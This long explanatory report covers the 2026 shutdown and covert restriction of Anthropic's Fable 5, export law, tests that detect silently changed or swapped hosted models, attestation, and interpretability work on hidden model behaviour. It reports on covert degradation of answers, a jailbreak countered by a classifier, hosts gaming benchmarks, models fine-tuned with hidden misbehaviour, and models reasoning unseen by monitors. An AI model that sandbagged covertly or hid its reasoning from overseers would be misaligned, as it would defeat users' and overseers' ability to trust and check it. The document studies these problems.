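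Anthropic said it suspended access for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An operator may know a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, but none of these establishes citizenship. A French engineer in Texas, for example, looks like an American customer. Many requests also come from other companies' programs, whose users Anthropic never deals with. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that companies may have to control every internal tool and automated agent that passes requests to a restricted model. Because mistakes carried penalties and there was no time to build a system of checks, excluding all users was the safest way to comply.

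Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, which made the damage much smaller. GitHub (2026) had added Fable 5 to Copilot on launch day. It suspended the model on 12 June, apologised, and told users that the other Claude models were unaffected. At GitLab, another code-hosting site, everyone who had selected Fable 5 in the chat assistant got an error, according to GitLab's incident record, *Duo* (2026). Engineers stopped the errors by removing the model from GitLab's services, and users had to pick another by hand. Greenberg Traurig singled out companies whose systems automatically adopt the latest model, since some may have come to depend on Fable 5 without anyone deciding to.

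The shutdown is good evidence that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn in an evening, but weaker evidence of how much harm that can do. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few customers could have built much on it. An order against a model that businesses had used for a year would do far more harm.

The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The rule was workable for a short list of known customers, though not for the general public. But those customers had little assurance of keeping access, because Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's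 Mythos* (2026).

He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring public access the next day. In exchange, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, the company promised to find and fix security problems on its own initiative, contribute to standards for later models and tell officials about malicious use. The service customers got back had a new classifier, trained by Anthropic, that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests and sent them to Opus 4.8 instead.

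The government has kept the power it used. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that no such review was required. He also said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. Later in July, House members proposed a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents (TechRepublic, *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, 2026).

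### The Pentagon as a customer

Months before the shutdown, the American military had objected to its dependence on Anthropic. The company refused to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which barred the department and its partners from using the company's products. The label was still in force in mid-June, according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), and Anthropic was fighting it in court.

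In that litigation, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable its model or alter the model's behaviour before or during a military operation if it decided that the military was crossing the company's limits. This argument closely resembles Stallman's about servers. Anthropic answered that once the model was running inside the military's systems, the company had no access that would let it switch the model off or change it.

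If Anthropic was right, the military had something closer to a copy of the model than a subscription to it, and most of the worry about a remote switch no longer applies. The military would still have lacked the freedom to modify the model, which free software also provides. The original dispute was about this kind of change, because the Pentagon wanted a model without certain restrictions and only Anthropic could supply one. An organisation with the weights and the right to modify them could have tried to train the restrictions out itself. Whether anyone should be able to do that with a model this capable is a separate question, and many people would want to keep the restrictions at issue.

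The dispute also suggests that large customers can negotiate protection against a switch-off, but monthly subscribers cannot. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order, which withdrew the model from the public much as government lawyers had feared Anthropic might withdraw it from the military.

### Where export rules stop

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the letter three days later could have made the company stop distributing them and stop running the model for customers. It could not have disabled the copies that people had already downloaded, because a weight file works without its maker's permission. Something similar was true of Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a series of Chinese models with downloadable weights and was one of the models that reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's tests. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two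 Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether open-weight models with the same capability remained unrestricted and in public use.

American export rules treat hosted models and published software very differently. Exporting usually means sending something out of the country, but under the rules on "deemed exports", a company can also export technology by releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. The question in June was whether letting someone use a model releases any technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't. A user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. The export bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

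Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training a new model on a large number of its answers. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a binary, with much work, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude binaries. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make a binary a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

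Rozenshtein, a law professor, is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority plausible, partly because some of a model's answers, such as instructions for building a cyber weapon, might count as controlled technology. But he too doubts that remote use is an export. He points out that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the rules to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if they already applied. He considers weights the clearest fit for export control, since they are the technology itself. A startup called Legion LegalTech sued the government over the order in late June, according to Lawfare, and Lutnick lifted the controls about a week later.

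Published software has a much stronger legal position. The export regulations exempt software that its makers have made widely available to the public, and American sanctions law similarly exempts "informational materials". The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the export exemption, but that exemption suits a file anyone can download much better than a hosted model, whose users never receive a file. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but not published weights. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

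It is doubtful that access to a hosted model counts as an export, but access is easy to stop because one company holds the weights and can comply with a government letter within hours. Unpublished weights are plainly technology that a government could control. Published weights are probably exempt, and nobody can recall them anyway. This protection covers only models that are already published, since a government could change the exception or order a company not to publish its next model.

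Sanctions have mostly affected the people and services around free software. In October 2024 the Linux kernel project removed about a dozen Russians from its list of maintainers, who are responsible for particular parts of the code, because of American sanctions. They lost their official role, much as Organic Maps lost its GitHub account, but they could still run the kernel, change it and share their own version. Sanctions would probably affect an open-weight model in the same way. Its users might lose the download site, the updates and any company that hosts it for them, but they would keep the files they had saved.

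### How far the control argument carries over

Stallman's warning about programs that somebody else controls fits hosted models better than most of the programs he had in mind. Xerox could refuse him the printer's source code, but the printer still worked. BitMover gave the kernel developers three months' notice, and BitKeeper still ran on their computers. Fable 5's users had a few hours' notice, and then had no copy of the model to run.

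A copy of the model would have protected them, even if it was not free software. A closed weight file, under a licence that forbade changing or sharing it, would have kept working on 13 June just as well as a free one. The right to share matters to people who did not save a copy in time, and the right to change a model matters to someone in the Pentagon's position. Having a copy is the main protection against a simple switch-off, so this part of the argument supports open weights but not everything the free software movement asks for.

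The withdrawals so far have also been fairly mild, because users had alternatives. GPT-4o's users could switch to GPT-5, and Fable 5's users could switch to Opus 4.8. Most of these substitutes were hosted models too, so the same company or government could withdraw them. They still offer some protection, since one order is much less likely to remove every model than to remove a particular one.

The power to withdraw a model is sometimes desirable, which is a difficulty for the control argument. If the Amazon jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks described, Anthropic could have prevented harm by shutting the model down in an evening. Nobody could have done that if the weights had been published.

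## How users can tell that a hosted model has changed

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's users found out at once. An operator can also change a model without telling anyone, as Stallman warned about servers in general. Researchers have since built statistical tests that catch some of these changes, though they work much better on open-weight models than on closed ones.

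### Fable 5's hidden restriction

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it published a 319-page system card, a document describing the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Users could tell when most of the safeguards were triggered, because the service notified them when it passed a request to the older Opus 4.8.

Anthropic made an exception for requests about building frontier models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that spread one training run across many computers. For these requests, it wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable 5 would still answer, but less well.

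Anthropic gave three examples of how it might do this. Prompt modification rewrites the user's request, or adds instructions to it, before the model receives it. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the operator adds to the model's calculations partway through its layers to push the answers in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the originals unchanged, so the operator can apply the extra weights to only some requests. *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage*, an essay on the episode, notes that Anthropic never confirmed which of the methods it used.

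Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The 0.03% is an average over all organisations, so it understates the effect on the few affected. If those organisations sent an ordinary amount of traffic, close to a third of their requests would have got weakened answers. They probably sent much more, so the real share was lower, but still well above 0.03%.

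Anthropic wrote that using safeguards to enforce its terms against building competing models "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". It feared that other developers would build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. This explains the restriction better than its secrecy. Presumably a competitor who saw that a request was blocked would have known to reword it or try another company's model.

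*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the reaction to the covert limits. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it helped people who say that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried.

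Howard's objection would apply equally to an open refusal, and it is the easier one to answer, since companies commonly decline to help their rivals. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction but calls the hidden version a serious mistake. The secrecy also harmed people who were not competitors. A researcher who got a poor answer about training a model could not tell whether Fable 5 had reached its limit or Anthropic had weakened it. Anthropic's interventions would also have affected the results of anyone measuring the model's ability in this field.

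Hiding a safeguard also hides its mistakes. Fable 5's visible safeguards made many. According to *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage*, one developer typed "hi" and the service moved the conversation to Opus 4.8, and an immunology professor found that the word "cancer" set off the biology filter. These users could complain because they had seen a notice. A user wrongly caught by the hidden restriction would have thought that Fable 5 was not very good.

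Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Goldman. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, describes a restriction that works like the others. In the app, the service passes the request to Opus 4.8 and names the model that answered. Programs that use the API get a refusal with a reason, unless their developers have chosen an automatic fallback. Anthropic also acknowledged there that the first version of the restriction involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", and that early prototypes caused repeated failures of reasoning.

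No outsider had detected the restriction. People learned of it because Anthropic had written it down, and they had to take Anthropic's word that it was gone.

### Accidental changes

Some changes surprise the company as well. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of the model flattering them and praising plainly bad ideas. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days later. It said it had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which had weakened the signals that limited flattery. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway.

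A provider can also change a model's instructions without changing its weights. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt and began publishing its prompts. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three such incidents with Grok's prompt that year, two of which xAI blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Outsiders can read the published prompts but cannot check that the server uses the same text.

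Users caught these changes quickly because the results were so odd, but a subtler fault can last much longer. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that bugs in Anthropic's servers degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before the company detected them, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had the weights, the code and the logs, so access to a model's internals is not enough to catch a change unless somebody also keeps checking the answers.

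### Comparing two samples of answers

A hosted model's answers are partly random, so asking the same question twice can't settle whether the model has changed. Asking the model for its name doesn't help much either, because the hidden instructions can supply any name. But if the weights, instructions and settings stay the same, each possible answer should come up about as often as before. In a two-sample test, the tester checks this by collecting answers from the service and from a reference, meaning a source known to run the right model, and working out whether chance alone could explain the difference.

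Suppose you ask a model to pick red, green or blue at random. Models tend to have favourites, which makes the question useful for telling them apart. You ask the reference model 100 times and the hosted service 100 times, then compare the answers.

| Answer | Reference | Service | Expected from each if they are the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 50 | 36 | 43 |
| Green | 30 | 34 | 32 |
| Blue | 20 | 30 | 25 |

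The expected numbers are averages of the two counts. A standard formula, Pearson's chi-squared statistic, adds up the gaps between the real counts and the expected ones:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The total over all six counts is 4.53, with 2.28 from red, 0.25 from green and 2.00 from blue. Two identical models would produce a total at least this large about 10% of the time by chance. Testers usually want this probability, called the p-value, to be below 5% before they claim a difference. The result is a reason to suspect that the service is different, but it doesn't show that it is.

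If you had asked each of them 200 times and got the same proportions, the total would double to 9.06 and the p-value would fall to about 1%. The difference would be the same size as before, but you would have enough answers to detect it. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real difference the test's power, and a tester can usually increase it by asking more questions.

Counting works for one-word answers, but two long answers are almost never identical. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, dealt with this by measuring how similar answers are. In the simplest version, the similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then calculates a distance between the two sets of answers:

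distance = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the service's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

If the same model produced both sets of answers, answers from different sets resemble each other about as much as answers from the same set, and the distance is close to zero. To judge whether a distance is too large to be due to chance, the tester can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two sets at random, recalculate the distance each time, and count how often it is at least as large as the original.

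Gao and colleagues tried the test on open-weight models that they had altered themselves. They had quantised some, which means storing the weights with fewer digits so that the model is cheaper to run, and added a watermark to others, which skews the choice of words so that software can later recognise the text. With an average of only ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so in a typical case it would miss a real change more than a fifth of the time. It was much weaker at detecting a mild form of quantisation, from 32 bits per weight to 16. It was better at detecting that someone had substituted another model, and usually failed only when the two models were closely related.

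In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints through which nine companies sold access to four of Meta's open-weight Llama models. (An endpoint is one model as served by one company.) Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published, even though an endpoint passed if it matched either the full-precision weights or the common 16-bit version. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and the answers from its copy of one small Llama model differed from those of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Testing an endpoint on one set of prompts cost at most a dollar.

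One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclosed this in the paper and published their code and a million model answers, so anyone can repeat the analysis. A more serious limit is that a failed test shows an endpoint differs, but not why. Quantisation, a hidden instruction or a bug can each make an endpoint fail, and some changes improve the answers.

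### Watching for changes every hour

An audit like this describes a service at one moment. Detecting when a model changes requires repeated testing, which soon becomes expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found a much cheaper method for services that return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to the most likely next tokens. One reply from such a service contains between 5 and 20 precise numbers as well as a word. They send the letter "x", ask for a single token back and compare the average log probability of each candidate token at different times.

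The researchers tested this method on models they had altered slightly and found that it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Running it every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. Over more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten companies and found 37 suspected changes. They asked several of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI did not reply.

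Open weights do not guarantee a stable service, since open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes. This is partly because most of the endpoints served open-weight models, but the rate of change also differed between companies. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together had three changes in about 11 years of tracking, summed across their endpoints, and OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. The other companies had 34 in about 31 years, roughly four times the rate. A large company can therefore keep its promise to hold a version of a closed model fixed. A small company that hosts an open model may keep adjusting it, though its customers can move to a more stable host.

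The method has gaps. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned log probabilities. Companies can also make the test harder to run. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API, so a one-token test is impossible there. Every method the researchers tried had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a popular kind of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, because LoRA changes the model so little. Anthropic had listed parameter-efficient fine-tuning among the possible methods for Fable 5's hidden restriction.

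The 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues describes a test that doesn't need log probabilities. At a temperature of zero a model should always choose the top-scoring token, so most prompts produce the same first word every time. On a few prompts, two tokens are practically tied for the top score, and the first word switches between them. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie. If a model used to answer one of these prompts with "the" half the time and "a" the other half, and now answers only with "the", something has probably changed.

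The researchers found such prompts by trial and error for 78% of 131 endpoints. They checked an earlier group of 53 endpoints every day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of one host, Together AI, confirms one of them. The company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to an entirely different model with 14 billion.

A test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time will average more than one a day if it runs every hour. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that handles this by accumulating evidence across checks, using statistics that remain valid however often the tester looks. The monitor also uses the same prompts for every model, so the tester doesn't have to find new ones after each change.

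### Resold access

People who cannot buy a closed model from its maker, because of the price or because the maker does not serve their country, sometimes buy it from an unofficial reseller. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such services whose addresses appeared in the work behind 187 academic papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly when bought from Google. The versions the three resellers sold under that name answered about 37% correctly.

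Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model's habits supports the suspicion of a swap but cannot prove it or show what the reseller intended. The results also cover only three services, so they do not show that nearly half of this market is fake. Even so, swaps could damage research, because a paper may report a result about one model when another produced it, and neither its authors nor its readers could tell.

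Checking a reseller has become cheap. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a service five simple multiple-choice questions 50 times each, apply the chi-squared test from the example above to each question and combine the five p-values. For the four models whose costs they worked out, a 250-request audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents and reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. The method can also estimate what share of traffic a reseller diverts to a cheaper model. In simulations where the reseller diverted half, the estimate was typically off by about six percentage points.

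The test also failed some honest services, because minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a lower limit on answer length, made some unaltered models fail often. A customer who gets a bad result therefore has reason to question the reseller but not yet to accuse it of fraud. A dishonest reseller could also learn to recognise the test's five questions and send only those to the real model.

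### What a closed model can be compared with

These tests all need something to compare the service with. For an open-weight model, anyone with a large enough computer can run the published weights to get an independent reference. For a closed model from a reseller, the maker's own service can be the reference. But if the maker itself is under suspicion, its customers can only compare its answers with those it gave them earlier.

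Comparing a service's current behaviour with its past behaviour can show that it changed, but not whether the model was originally what the company claimed. This method would not have caught Fable 5's hidden restriction, because Anthropic had applied it since launch and customers had no unrestricted version for comparison. The restriction also applied only to certain subjects, so a monitor that sends the letter "x" or asks for a colour would not trigger it. To find it, a tester would have had to ask many questions about training large models and know how good the unweakened answers would have been.

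*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes an audit that needs no reference model, but it covers only the narrow question of whether a service spends as much effort on reasoning as the customer has bought. Most other recent methods depend even more heavily on a reference. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that typically takes 100 answers from a copy of the model on the tester's own machine for each answer from the service, then checks whether the service's tokens rank as expected among the copy's choices. Testers need the model's weights to do this.

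A dishonest host can also adapt to the tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers hosts that substitute a cheaper model at random for some requests, behave well when they recognise a benchmark, or return less information. Treating test questions differently from ordinary ones is risky for the host, because it creates inconsistencies that someone could find. But an outsider who finds nothing wrong still can't be sure that the host is honest.

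### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can provide evidence of what they are running. They have a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the machine whose contents the operator cannot ordinarily read or alter. Checking a model this way, which engineers call attestation, goes roughly as follows:

1. As the program starts, the processor calculates a hash of it, a short number that would come out completely different if a single character changed. The program can then calculate a hash of the weights.
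2. The processor signs the result with a secret key tied to that particular chip.
3. The user's software checks the signature with the help of the chipmaker's public records, and compares the hashes with the ones it expected.
4. If they match, it sends the question over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

A user of an open-weight model could download the weights, calculate their hash and confirm that the host was running the same file, not a quantised copy. This would be better than any statistical test. In 2024 Apple announced a similar arrangement for the AI requests its devices send to its servers. The devices would send data only to machines whose software appeared in a public log.

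For a closed model, a matching hash shows that the company is running the same file as yesterday. It does not show what the file does, and outsiders cannot calculate the hash themselves. If the company let an auditor examine the weights, the auditor could publish the hash. Customers would then know that they were getting the model the auditor had examined, but they would still be relying on the auditor's judgement of it.

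The hash can reveal changes only to what it covers. A company that attested only to its weights could rewrite every incoming prompt without changing the hash. If the hash also covered the filters, hidden instructions and steering vectors, it would reveal any later change to them. It would not have exposed Fable 5's hidden restriction, because the original hash would already have included it. To find such a restriction, outsiders or a trustworthy person acting for them would need to read the code and instructions.

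Users also have to trust the chipmaker and the security of the chips. In 2025, academic researchers extracted the signing keys from some of Intel's server processors by attaching equipment to the memory, for under $1,000. This is a serious weakness here because the operator the user is trying to check often has physical access to the machine.

Cryptography could remove the need to trust a chip. With each answer, the operator would send a mathematical proof that a particular set of weights had produced it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues report that one such system took several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, far too slow for a chat service. Fixing the random numbers in advance takes less computation. If the operator and a tester who has the weights use the same random numbers, the tester can work out which tokens the model should have chosen, and small differences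 between machines will cause only a few mismatches. Because the tester needs the weights, this method does not help customers of a closed model.

Attestation and cryptographic proofs need the operator's cooperation, but anyone who can buy access to the model can run the statistical tests without the operator's consent or knowledge.

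## What publishing the weights lets outsiders check

Statistical tests and secure hardware can show, at best, that a server is running a particular weight file. They reveal little about how the model will answer a question nobody has tried. Users of a free program can learn more about its untested behavior by reading the source code. Downloading a model doesn't allow similar inspection, although supporters of open weights often suggest that it does. The gap narrowed in 2026, and reading source code has also protected people less well than its reputation suggests.

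### What readers of source code found and missed

Suppose you suspect that your address-book program sends your contacts to its maker. Watching the program run can't rule this out, because it might send them only once a year. With the source code, you can search for every place where the program opens a network connection. If there are none, and the program on your computer was built from that code, it isn't sending your contacts anywhere.

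Public access exposes flaws only if someone looks for them. OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts web traffic, let a computer test a connection by sending a short message and asking for it back. The sender also stated the message's length, which OpenSSL did not check. Someone who sent one byte but claimed to have sent 64,000 would get back that byte followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, which could include passwords. This mistake, known as Heartbleed, was in public code for more than two years before researchers at Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it independently in 2014. It affected roughly half a million web servers. OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

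Reading the code also proves little if the program on your computer doesn't match it. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how this can happen. He altered a compiler, the program that translates source code into a binary, so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program it added a password that only he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he also made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a copy of itself. He compiled this version once and then deleted both changes from the source code. After that, whenever someone compiled the clean source code with the tampered compiler, it put the changes back.

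The remedy is for several people to compile the same code independently and compare the results. Their files would ordinarily differ slightly because compilers record details such as the time and folder name. Projects that adopt reproducible builds remove these differences, so everyone who compiles a given version gets an identical file, and any tampered copy will differ. Volunteers have done this for well over 90% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler worked out a related check for Thompson's attack. You compile the compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the same source code again, and compare the output with the compiler you suspect. A tampered compiler will not match unless the unrelated one contains the same trick.

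Reproducible builds would not have exposed the backdoor in xz, a free compression tool on nearly every Linux system. Over more than two years, a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent in useful work and became one of xz's maintainers. Early in 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with hidden code that let the holder of a secret key run commands on some Linux machines over the network. The code was in what looked like ordinary test files, and the instructions for unpacking it were only in the release archive, not in the public repository where people would normally read the code. Debian built its package from the archive, so anyone who repeated the build would have got the same backdoor.

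Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, caught the backdoor that March because logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than it should have. He noticed the delay by measuring, but he could trace it to the backdoor because the files were public. The backdoor had not yet reached the versions of Linux that most servers use.

### NHS England and AI bug-finding

AI models can now do much of the code review that nobody did for OpenSSL, for attackers as well as maintainers. In 2026 this persuaded some organisations to close their code. Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, did so in April. In an announcement quoted by FOSS Force (2026), it argued that staying open would mean accepting "increasing risk to customer data".

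NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, made the same decision that month. Researchers with access to Anthropic's Mythos model had warned it that the model could find severe flaws in open source software used across the health service, according to HSJ, a magazine for health managers. Staff had to make every code repository private by 11 May unless the Engineering Board approved an exception, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026). A spokesperson called the measure temporary, according to heise's *FSFE warns*.

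Six months later there was no sign of a reversal. Näder (2026) reported in *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Free Software Foundation Europe) that about a third of the repositories had disappeared since May, including code for vaccinations and screening. Mythos may not be the whole explanation, because NHS England had taken down its open source policy pages the previous December (Digital Health News, *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages*).

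Britain's Government Digital Service advised public bodies to keep their source code open. Its *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* (2026) conceded that public code can modestly speed up an attacker's analysis, perhaps more so with AI, but attributed most of the danger to flaws that nobody fixes quickly. It added that attackers can also probe running services and analyse binaries, and that making a repository private does not remove copies people have already made. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026) notes that outsiders had archived the code in the NHS case.

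NHS England still had some reason to worry. The security firm ControlPlane used Claude models to scan 349 codebases from 33 British public bodies and found leaked credentials or other weaknesses in two-thirds of them (Kobie, 2026, *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*). For 18 months, the Planning Inspectorate had left a working credential for all its document-sharing sites on public view. Hiding the repository would have kept later visitors from seeing the credential, but only cancelling the credential would have stopped someone who had already copied it. ControlPlane could report the problem only because it could see the code.

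Closing the source code of a program that runs only on its owner's servers does hinder attackers, because they have no binary to analyse either. Any copy of the source they saved becomes less useful as new code replaces it. But the owner also loses outside readers like ControlPlane, so the net benefit depends largely on how fast someone repairs the flaws that AI finds. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so maintainers can no longer count on keeping the flaw quiet while they prepare a repair.

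Finding flaws has also become much easier than dealing with them. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open source projects. AI bug-finding therefore strengthens the case for publishing code if its maintainers can act on the findings, and weakens it if nobody maintains the code.

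### What a weight file allows

A weight file has no source code for a person or an AI to read, but people who download one can study the model in ways that customers of a hosted model can't. They can run it without anyone else's hidden instructions or filters, and because the file doesn't change, other researchers can later repeat their measurements on the same model. They can record the numbers inside the model as it works and use them to train a probe, a small classifier that tries to tell, for example, whether the model is treating a statement as true. They can also switch off part of the network and see which answers get worse, or train the model further and see what changes.

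All of these are experiments, and an experiment covers only the cases that somebody thought to try. A model could, for example, give sound medical advice except when a question mentions one brand of drug. To make ordinary software do this, a programmer would have to write an instruction about the brand, and a careful reader of the code could find it. The brand's name appears nowhere in the weight file. The bias is spread over a great many numbers that also affect other answers, and a tester would probably discover it only by asking about that brand.

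### Reading the neurons

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model mean. Many of a language model's weights belong to neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from its input and adds a fixed pattern to the model's running calculation in proportion to that number. If every neuron had one intelligible job, people could read a model neuron by neuron, much as they read a program.

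For years most researchers thought interpreting a network's internals was hopeless, because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that unrelated concepts share neurons when a network has more concepts to represent than neurons. Researchers therefore trained additional models, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts.

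In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for this explanation. As a working hypothesis, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) supported his view in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* with tests on an open-weight Qwen model. When they kept only the most active 8% or so of neurons for each token in the parts of the model they tested, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons describe a model's workings about as compactly as sparse autoencoders do.

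Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of only what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

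A network of legible neurons is still very hard to read because it has so many of them. inneratom-ai (2026) ran Goodfire's test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed more neurons per token but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose about twentyfold to nearly 290,000. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

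The most useful result for auditors comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which took open-weight models fine-tuned to behave badly in hidden ways and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. This helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour, much as comparing two versions of a program shows a programmer what has changed. The paper also examined models that had supposedly "unlearned" dangerous knowledge about hacking, and concluded that most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Further training may therefore only make a model's fault harder to see, whereas a repair to source code can delete the faulty line.

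Outsiders can study a model's internals only if they have its weights. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, thinks at least some of Goodfire's results will transfer to the leading companies' unpublished designs, but notes that outsiders can't check. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its original goal of fully explaining how models work and now concentrates on monitoring models and explaining particular cases of bad behaviour. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Inspecting models' internals becomes more valuable as they write out less of their reasoning.

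### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

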